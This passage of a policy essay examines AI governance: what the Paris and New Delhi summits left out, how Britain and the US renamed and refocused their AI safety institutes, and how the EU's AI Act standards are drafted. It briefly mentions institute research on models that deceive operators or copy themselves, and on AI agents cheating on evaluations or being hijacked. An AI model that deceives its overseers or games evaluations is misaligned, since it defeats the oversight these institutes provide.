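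The resulting statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the list of signatories, has six priorities, beginning with access to AI and the digital divide. It commends Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety and "notes" the voluntary commitments companies made there. It promises further work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information, but it does not mention the thresholds. Its concrete projects are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. The signatories also claimed that this was the first time a summit had discussed AI and energy in a format open to groups beyond governments. Energy was already on the ministers' program at Seoul, so the claim to be first depends on the open format.

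The Paris summit angered critics concerned with severe risks. Wildeford complains in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the organizers moved Bengio's scientific report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned, into one of many side events and then ignored it. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement because it was too vague, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the coming disruption of work, of which only the second is usually considered a safety issue.

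The unions and rights groups had used the same two words about Bletchley. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green used them about Paris too, though they welcomed the shift away from existential threats. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) wanted more discussion of access to computing power and of fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government wanted the text to cover danger more fully. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign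 separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with.

Birtwistle has a point, since the British objection is mostly to what the text left out. If Twycross's explanation is complete, the objection was a protest against the agenda. But the British government could also have had reasons for staying close to Washington that it would not put in a letter.

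### New Delhi

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and, for the first time, let people attend without an invitation. The summit began on February 16, 2026, lasted a week and recorded 600,000 participants, compared with roughly 100 at Bletchley and just over 1,000 in Paris by Alanoca and Okolo's figures. The government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand and accepted civil society events into the main program. Hickok and colleagues, who criticize the summit, held one of these events, with more than 400 people.

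The day before India's AI Impact Summit opened, Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, published an analysis of the 793 public events on the program, *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Gupta found that central and state government bodies helped organize about 40 percent of the events, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 percent. The chief executives had their own roundtable, and there was a plenary for leaders, but labor leaders and human rights defenders had no session of similar rank.

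Gupta also searched the program for keywords. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. Gupta calls this analysis rough. It also covers only the program as announced, before anyone had spoken, and a session with a bland title about welfare might be entirely about people who wrongly lost their rations.

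The count also has no baseline. None of the eight roundtable titles at Bletchley contains any of those rights terms, so a similar search would have made the British program look just as bad. And if Gupta's two groups of organizers don't overlap, about 200 events in New Delhi had neither government nor industry behind them, many times the number of events on Bletchley's entire first day. His point about rank is better evidence, because even 200 events do little for campaigners if the people who can act on them are in another building.

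Organizers did not admit civil society to India's AI summit on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, although heads of state and senior executives attended, according to Hickok and colleagues. Security may have been part of the reason, as it often is when heads of state gather, but it doesn't explain why a chief executive was a smaller risk than a professor or a campaigner. Hickok and colleagues observe that India granted the terms on which civil society took part without negotiating them, and a host can withdraw access granted this way for a day.

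More than 90 countries signed the declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, and China, which had held back in Seoul. Supporters liked its emphasis on sovereignty, wider access to computing and data, and locally useful technology. Hickok and colleagues criticize it for falling short on human rights and for having no way to check whether anyone keeps their voluntary commitments.

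Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, went to the India summit to argue for multilateralism, meaning rules made by states through bodies such as the UN. The year before, under Brazil's presidency, the BRICS group of emerging economies had asked the UN to take the lead on AI. But Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, notes that the summit's declaration does not explicitly mention multilateralism or the UN. It calls instead for "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies take part alongside states. Lula signed the declaration, though Dias cites a report that he was reluctant to.

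The complaint comes from Dias and from Brazilian experts and campaigners, not from a formal protest by the Brazilian government. The government had other business in New Delhi, where Lula signed agreements with India on minerals and digital cooperation and met the head of Google to discuss a closer partnership.

India may have left the UN out of the New Delhi declaration to get the United States to sign. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, which referred to the UN repeatedly, but it signed the New Delhi text. Two declarations are thin evidence, and they differ in many other ways. But a host that wants every country to sign has to draft a text that the most reluctant one will accept, and Brazil was evidently willing to sign without the wording it preferred.

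### What each side thinks it lost

Safety researchers see a steady decline in the summits' attention to severe risks, which they find hard to defend when AI systems have become so much more capable. Severe risks were the subject of the Bletchley summit and half of the ministers' program in Seoul, then part of one of the five themes in Paris. Countries at Bletchley committed to developing state-led testing, depending on their circumstances. In a 2025 statement, Anthropic asked governments to help measure dangerous capabilities and to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, but the Paris statement only notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

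Rights groups don't accept that they gained the place on the program that safety researchers lost. Alanoca and Okolo write that societal impact was never central to any summit from 2023 on and now seems to have dropped out. This slightly overstates the case for Paris, where work was one of five themes, but its network of job observatories offers only modest help to workers fired by an algorithm.

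Both complaints can be true, because neither group gained the space the other lost. Most of it went to innovation, investment and the promotion of national companies. This counts somewhat against the argument that frontier risk distracts from present harms, since present harms did not take the place of frontier risk when it shrank on these programs.

India and other governments outside the West see the history of the summits differently. Britain invited Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Brazil to Bletchley, but no African or Latin American government was in the smaller group on the second day or among the leaders who signed in Seoul. At Bletchley, Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, but receiving a grant does not give a country a say over the agenda. Many governments care at least as much about who will own the computers and data as about whether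 a future model might deceive its makers. India put the question of ownership first at the New Delhi summit, and Hickok and colleagues worry that it will lose priority again once the summits return to Europe.

The Trump administration objects to both safety-focused agendas and global rules. A rule agreed by 60 governments would give 59 foreign governments influence over an industry whose leading companies are mostly American. A safety-focused agenda also rests on the assumption that building too fast is the main mistake to avoid, while Vance treated moving too slowly as the greater one in his speech. The administration's own accord with six AI companies in September 2026 suggests that it can accept safety as a subject when Washington chooses the terms, so its objection to summits may be largely about the venue.

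### Two omissions put to the test

The safety researchers' strongest example is the thresholds for severe risk, which twenty-seven governments and the EU had raised in writing. France chose the themes, so it could have put the thresholds on the program, and India and the steering committee could at least have pressed for their inclusion.

It is less clear why the proposals were absent from the Paris program. France chose the summit's title and themes in 2024, but it presented them as broadening the conversation, kept trust in AI among the themes, and never had to announce that it was excluding anything. The decision to give Bengio's report a side event is the most specific act critics can point to. The Seoul ministers had also promised to develop the proposals together before Paris. If none of the 27 ever drafted one, France had no proposal to block and chose not to ask for one.

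Governments might not have agreed on thresholds even if France had kept the summit's earlier theme. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the summit and would very probably have refused. That can't explain France's choice, which came half a year earlier, but it means there were two obstacles, the change of theme and the likely American refusal, each perhaps sufficient to stop a text with American support. Lukes's test is to imagine both removed. In that case, the governments that had signed in Seoul would at least have had to discuss thresholds, and Britain's complaint about national security suggests that it would have welcomed that. Some of the work continued in the companies, more than 16 of which had committed to safety plans by then. France's control of the agenda therefore probably kept heads of government from discussing thresholds, but it is much less certain that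 it prevented an agreement.

The Bletchley summit left out the older and simpler systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a visit from the police. More than 100 organizations and experts raised these systems in a letter only two days before the summit, but people at the official events had made similar points in October. Only the British government could have added the subject to the program. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the letter's coordinators, accused the government of letting AI businesses set the agenda. Its early talks with those companies make that plausible, but a government that had decided for itself to hold a summit on frontier AI would probably have held them too.

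The British government published its decision to exclude these harms from the Bletchley summit, along with its reasons. It did not deny the harms but left them to other venues. Some of those were serious venues, such as the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights at the time. But the members of the Council of Europe and the G7 are mostly European or rich states. The division of labor made more sense for a British worker than for a Kenyan one, because Kenya attended the summit but belongs to neither body.

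Later summits suggest what would have happened if Britain had put the subject on the agenda. Seoul discussed jobs and bias, and Paris had a theme on work, but neither produced a promise that would stop an employer from firing someone by algorithm. A wider agenda at Bletchley would probably have led to more paragraphs without such promises. On frontier risk, though, Bletchley produced a scientific report and a plan for government testing, both of which outlasted the meeting. Britain could have proposed a similar report on algorithms in welfare and policing, and a first summit with the world's attention was the best chance to do it. That lost chance seems to me more serious than the missing session.

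### Geneva and the Paris Call

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. Participants learned this only in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host and then hold the 2028 summit, but in March 2026 Hickok and colleagues still described that as unconfirmed. They want the Geneva summit to keep the priorities of poorer countries at the core of its agenda, and fear that fewer campaigners and academics from those countries will be able to come. Alanoca and Okolo ask the hosts to involve civil society in designing the program, choose dates that suit people from different regions and help with costs in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Both groups are making their requests more than a year ahead, so the requests have a better chance of success than a letter sent two days before the opening.

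France has meanwhile sought agreement among a smaller group. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

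A host that invites only willing participants no longer has to write a text that the most reluctant government in the world would accept. The text still had to be acceptable to the ten companies that would be tested, which may explain the phrase "where appropriate". The thresholds that France promised in Seoul to help define are missing from this text too, although President Macron has put "safety" back in the title.

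## Government mandates: which risks AI safety institutes may study

A summit ends after a few days, but a ministry can keep a subject out of a safety institute's work for years. It doesn't have to dispute any of the institute's findings, because it decides what the institute looks into. It can do this through:

- the name, since people decide partly from the name whether to apply for a job at the institute or bring it a problem
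- the mandate, which gives managers a reason to refuse any proposal that falls outside it
- the budget, including grants that pay outside researchers to work on some subjects and not others
- appointments, because ministers usually choose the director and can often dismiss new staff easily

The choice of subjects matters a great deal for Britain's institute because it has little other power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained that the institute was not a regulator and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It can influence companies and ministers only through its findings, so a minister who rules out a subject removes nearly all the influence the institute could have had there.

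### What the British institute was founded to study

The launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. DSIT's founding paper listed four areas for the first tests:

1. help that AI could give to criminals and people seeking weapons
2. harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and psychological effects
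3. weaknesses in the safeguards on AI systems
4. loss of control, for example over models that deceive their operators or copy themselves

DSIT wrote that both safety and security were in scope, and expected the list to grow with the institute.

Fifteen months later, Peter Kyle removed bias from the list. He defended the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the department's work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and reliable) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant program, were dealing with bias, and that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. He also thought the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

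The founding paper contains a stronger argument for narrowing the mandate than any of these. DSIT pointed out that only governments can test AI for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It wanted the institute to do research that others couldn't or wouldn't do. A university can check a hiring tool for bias, but it lacks the classified information about weapons needed to assess some of a chatbot's answers. The institute also had good reason to specialize because it had only about two dozen researchers three months after its launch (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

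Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the UK government press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. Most of its scientists may well have spent their time that way, but harm to society was one of the four areas in its mandate. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, also notes that the institute had invited grant applications on whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services.

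Objecting in The Independent, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defense, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear systems that were not ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic on public services.

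Meyer thought the institute had also stopped looking at AI running out of control. Ten days later, Kyle warned in a letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, which suggests otherwise. The institute's first grant program under its new name covered human oversight and control of AI, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In October 2025, a minister listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects in a parliamentary answer headed "AI Security Institute".

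Kyle ruled out "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Because he said "such as", staff have to guess whether he also meant privacy and psychological harm, which came under the same heading in the founding paper. A cautious manager could drop those subjects without being told to, which would be another case of anticipated reaction.

### Where the work on bias went

The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, at most five weeks after Kyle cited it. It had paid a little over £465,000 to four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). Grants from the institute's new security fund could be worth up to £200,000 each, so three of the largest would exceed that total.

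All four projects found some bias. In one, Coefficient Systems and its partner wrote nearly identical CVs for four jobs, changed the names to suggest different ethnic groups and sexes, and had nine large language models rank the candidates. They repeated this 200 times per job for each model. One model favored black candidates and women for a human resources job, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering job. A team at King's College London found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital performed worse for patients with short medical records, such as emergency admissions.

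These results partly support Kyle. A small company could test nine models for bias without access to state secrets, so a security institute didn't have to do it. But somebody has to pay for such tests, and this program had ended.

The department had also just broken up its own specialist team. The institute's tests of social harm were meant to build partly on the work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded in 2018. The centre later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had about 33 staff in early 2024. On January 22, 2025, a month before Kyle's letter, the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that three other teams would absorb its work. The stated aim was to put specialists closer to the people introducing AI. This can work well, since an expert who sits with a government software team may catch a biased system before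 anyone uses it.

It also makes the work harder to trace. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many staff were now doing the unit's former work. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, gave no number and said the Government Digital Service had no direct equivalent. The day before, Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, had told Parliament that the unit's work on algorithmic transparency and the responsible use of AI in public services had joined that service.

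Ministers Clark (2025) and Narayan (2025) cited the fairness challenge after it had ended, in two written answers titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Clark presented it as part of the department's work on AI assurance, and Narayan added that equality and data protection law already applied to AI. The government had by then taken bias out of the AI Security Institute's work, but another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, described the challenge as government help with algorithmic bias and said the institute's work on safeguards complemented it.

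AI assurance did get new money. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million, more than twenty times the budget of the fairness challenge. The fund's stated purpose is to prepare for the new risks of "transformative AI". *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, by the trade association techUK, describes the fund as building on the fairness challenge, so some of the money may go to work on bias, but the stated purpose doesn't require it.

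In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that Kyle had said was dealing with bias. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while the Government Digital Service and work on misinformation went to the culture department. The same reorganization moved the government's equality office from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry. Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that a new government-backed consortium on AI assurance was still waiting to hear which department it would belong to. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop expects coordination to be much harder now that three departments share the work.

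### How the American government redefined bias

The US government kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical guidelines. The institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations.

In March 2025 NIST sent its partners a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, along with the development of tools for labeling synthetic content and tracing where it came from. It asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", and asked one group for testing tools that would expand America's global position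 in AI.

In July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop buying from companies whose chatbots showed partisan bias, which the order defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion (Michigan Public, 2025). Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". NIST had removed fairness as a goal four months earlier, and it now returned with a different meaning.

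It is reasonable to study political slant in AI, and EMEA Tribune's report mentions research showing that it can affect both liberals and conservatives. But removing it would not help someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects because of where they live. One researcher at a partner organization, who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisal, expected discrimination by income and other characteristics to go unchecked.

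It is unclear who wanted the new wording. Stella Biderman, whose nonprofit Eleuther worked with the institute, said the changes came more or less straight from the White House, and that the institute had to rewrite its plans to survive. WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House had been involved. The institute's staff had good reason to be afraid at the time, as Axios reported that the administration planned to include them in mass firings of probationary employees. Most of them were on probation because the institute was new. Nobody knew whether the administration objected to their work on AI safety or just found them easy to dismiss. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure in February, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

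### From safety institute to standards center

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TechYes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change* quotes his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

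The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks, because someone usually has to study a risk before anyone can demonstrate it. A center that follows the word strictly will tend to stick to dangers that others have already shown to be real. Loss of control is the obvious candidate for exclusion, because part of the old institute's job had been to find out whether models could become deceptive as they advanced.

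In practice, the center seems to have interpreted its instructions more loosely. An official presentation, NIST (2026), lists tests of AI in hacking, chemistry and biology. It also lists research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which is close to the old question about deception. The center continued the institute's experiments on hijacking AI agents and kept its national security task force, which NIST says had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

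The center's focus areas look quite different, however. The first is to support the spread of AI through the American economy, and the second is to shape international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI. Promoting American AI can conflict with the staff's other job of testing it for faults. The center has published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, including one on whether they advance the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. That evaluation concerns bias in what a model tells people, which is very different from discrimination in hiring.

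Other subjects moved to other parts of NIST. Its information technology laboratory runs a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organizations judge whether a system does good or harm in use. The laboratory also runs a project on detecting deepfakes for the courts. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, a set of guidelines on managing AI risks. As of March 2026, the revised version was still among NIST's future plans.

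### The consortium's six groups

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. Five cover testing AI systems, labeling data on risks and impacts, evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security. The sixth is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the last group will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. The list doesn't include discrimination, although the group's name suggests that work on bias has survived. Any work the consortium does on discrimination is more likely to be in the group on risks and impacts, whose name doesn't mention bias. Chemical and biological security is a better example of a subject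 that survived a change of name, since NIST is restarting the old consortium's group on it.

Outsiders will find it hard to check what NIST's AI consortium studies. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST never published records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or results. Existing members may have to sign an amendment reflecting the consortium's "refocused direction" (NIST, 2026). The amendment limits them to one approved public statement about the consortium, and NIST expects to see any opinion article before publication. Rules like these can stop companies from using membership as advertising, but they also make members less likely to complain in public if they think the consortium has dropped an important subject.

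### Who decides which models count

Four days after the renaming, Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

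The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The three agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. In March, NIST had described the center as the central hub for testing models across the government, and the center chaired a task force that included the NSA.

The center can still test models for hacking ability, and the agencies may ask for its help. But an intelligence agency now decides which models qualify, using a classified test that outside researchers can't examine. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify, even though biosecurity was on Lutnick's list.

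### The international network

The institutes have a joint body, which also changed its name. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union and Kenya. Its four priorities were research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

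In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement does not mention inclusion as a separate priority, though Kenya is still a member.

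The network's first guidance document followed in 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, get a model to show its full ability and make results comparable. An evaluator could apply most of this to tests for discrimination as easily as to tests for hacking. Governments that disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to measure them, which may be why all ten stayed in the network.

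Advice on method can also affect the choice of subject. The French institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform, and for whom. This is a sensible way to avoid producing reports that nobody reads, but evaluators who follow it will tend to give the lowest priority to subjects that no minister plans to act on.

### What stopped, continued and moved

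The table compares mandates, grant programs and official descriptions of the institutes' work. These sources are better evidence of what governments chose to support than of how many people worked on each subject.

| Subject | Before the changes of 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination, Britain | Part of one of the institute's four areas; grant applications invited | Outside the institute's focus; left to regulators, existing law and other officials |
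| Loss of control, Britain | One of the four areas | Continues, with grants for work on oversight and control |
| Crime, Britain | Part of the work on misuse | Expanded, with a new team working with the Home Office |
| Discrimination, United States | "AI fairness" in the partner agreement | Removed from the agreement; perhaps part of NIST's wider work on impacts |
| Misinformation and synthetic content, United States | Tools for labeling content and tracing its origin | Narrower projects for intelligence analysts and the courts |
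| Hacking and weapons, United States | A task force across several agencies | Continues and has grown, but the NSA sets the threshold for hacking ability |

Britain and the United States both put less emphasis on discrimination and maintained or expanded their security work. But frontier risks did not simply replace present harms. Britain expanded its work on AI-generated abuse images, a present harm, and American officials left loss of control, a frontier risk, off their list of examples.

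### Did the mandates keep bias off the agenda?

The British government itself raised the issue of bias by including it in the institute's founding paper. Kyle later removed it in a public announcement and gave Parliament his reasons.

There is now some evidence about what the institute would have done otherwise, the last of the four questions about an alleged nondecision. It had already invited grant applications on biased systems, so it would probably have funded at least some research on them. It is much less likely that bias would have become a large part of its work, given Hogarth's view of the institute's purpose.

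The other bodies do some of what Kyle promised. Regulators can enforce equality and data protection law, which the institute never could, and two of them used the fairness challenge to shape their guidance. But the institute was set up to test frontier models before and after release, and nothing the ministers named seems to replace that testing for bias. The only program devoted entirely to bias closed within weeks, and the specialist unit no longer existed by then. Kyle's transfer was therefore closer to an exclusion than his letter suggests.

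The American evidence is weaker. The March 2025 agreement shows which words NIST removed, but WIRED found it uncertain whether the new wording would change much of the research, and the consortium's records are not public. A comparison with Canada and Singapore, which still have institutes with "safety" in their names, could help. If those institutes test models for discrimination while the British and American bodies don't, that would be evidence that the changes of mandate made a difference.

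## Admission rules in standards bodies: the case of the EU's AI standards

While the British and American institutes were dropping discrimination from their agendas, the EU kept it on its own, at least formally. Its AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing, to look for bias in their data and reduce it. The Act doesn't explain how to do this or how much bias may remain. Most companies will look for the answers in the harmonized standards that two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. Their rules for admitting and dropping subjects therefore affect what the law will mean in practice.

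### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. In 2025 it replaced the request with a version that matched the final AI Act. The Commission chose the standards bodies as well as the subjects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, wrote in its January 2025 study *Bias baked in* that the Commission left out a third European standards organization, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

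CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. Their joint committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021 and has five working groups. Its national members, standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send delegations to plenary meetings. The table shows the stages a subject goes through, including the early assessment that the Commission added in late 2025.

| Stage | What can happen to a subject | Who decides |
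|---|---|---|
| Request | It goes in, in the Commission's words, or stays out | The Commission |
| Acceptance | It stops here if the organizations decline | CEN and CENELEC |
| Work item | It gets a project with its own scope clause, or has to wait | JTC 21's national members; the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC can hold up registration |
| Drafting | Experts reword it, narrow it or set it aside | The working group, by consensus |
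| Early assessment | It goes back for redrafting | The Commission |
| Public enquiry | It attracts comments, and the whole draft can fail | Anyone in a member country can comment; national members vote |
| Formal vote | It passes or fails with the rest of the text | National members |
| Citation in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette | It gains legal effect or doesn't | The Commission |
| Objection | It keeps its legal effect, fully or in part, or loses it | The Commission, after an EU government or the European Parliament objects |

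Subjects are most easily dropped in the first four stages, which the public can hardly see. The public enquiry is open to people outside the standards bodies, but by then the experts have finished a draft. A standard's scope clause can also exclude subjects. In late 2025, JTC 21 approved new scopes for its two standards on trustworthy AI, according to the November edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. One standard covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covers accuracy and robustness. An expert who wants a requirement on anything else has to find another project for it.

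EU law guarantees a place in this process to four organizations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They can join the working groups and comment on drafts, but they can't vote. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said its grants averaged €1.37 million a year for the consumer organization, ANEC, and €366,000 for the workers' organization, ETUC. This money has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to medical devices.

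These organizations have no vote, but they still have influence through leadership roles. A representative of the small-business organization leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the checks a company makes before selling a system). An ETUC representative leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive.

### Who sits on JTC 21

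CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The group's researchers instead searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who mentioned working on the committee, and found 143. Of these, 55 percent represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

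A sample like this can be biased, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their role in writing a new law's standards, while a civil servant may never mention it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, but acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people in the sample described themselves correctly, company representatives and consultants could make up anywhere from 39 to 68 percent of the experts, depending on who the other 57 were.

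At the time, the Commission acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also pointed out that it would review the finished standards and could refuse to endorse them, and that far more experts on fundamental rights were taking part than in work on other product-safety laws.

A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count, citing a survey that the inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Companies alone accounted for only 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so the two counts could both be right if many consultants described themselves as independent in the survey. The dispute would then be about whether those consultants are independent, which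 depends on who pays them, and consultants on JTC 21 don't have to declare that publicly.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to who shapes the text. More than half of the company representatives in the sample worked for European firms, but most of those firms had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One expert described how people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

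These accounts come mostly from anonymous insiders, and the rules provide some protection. A Microsoft employee has regularly led the Irish delegation but has to present the position the Irish committee agreed on. Such a delegate can still influence that position beforehand. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said companies can also have an advantage when drafting starts. It often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can send it in.

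### Texts from the international committee

Many of JTC 21's texts come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organizations. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. At the time, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led several of its working groups. People who had worked on both committees said JTC 21 was more diverse. The four organizations guaranteed a place in European standardization have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and attending is expensive. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney.

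SC 42 nevertheless works on a wider range of subjects. Its projects in late 2025 included AI that nudges people toward a choice, reports on AI incidents, and guidance on societal and ethical concerns. Its members don't have to follow a request from the Commission. But its documents often contain recommendations where a European standard would need requirements, and following them doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. A campaigner may therefore find it easier to get a subject onto SC 42's agenda but much harder to get practical results from it.

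The two committees clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. According to an expert who worked on both committees, American companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the European standard on quality management. Under the international definition of risk, a company could weigh risks to people's rights against risks to its own opportunities and profits. The same expert said that nobody on SC 42 had challenged this until the definition came up in JTC 21.

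The Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it addresses risks to the organization rather than the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights covered by the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, going through the international text line by line and departing from it where necessary. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the work by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC still put the international standard out for enquiry in November 2025, for adoption as an ordinary European standard without legal effect under the AI Act.

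### The pause on new proposals

On September 30, 2025, the joint technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI proposals that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. According to ETUC's newsletter, the responsible working group in practice has to deal with the comments from its enquiry before starting anything new.

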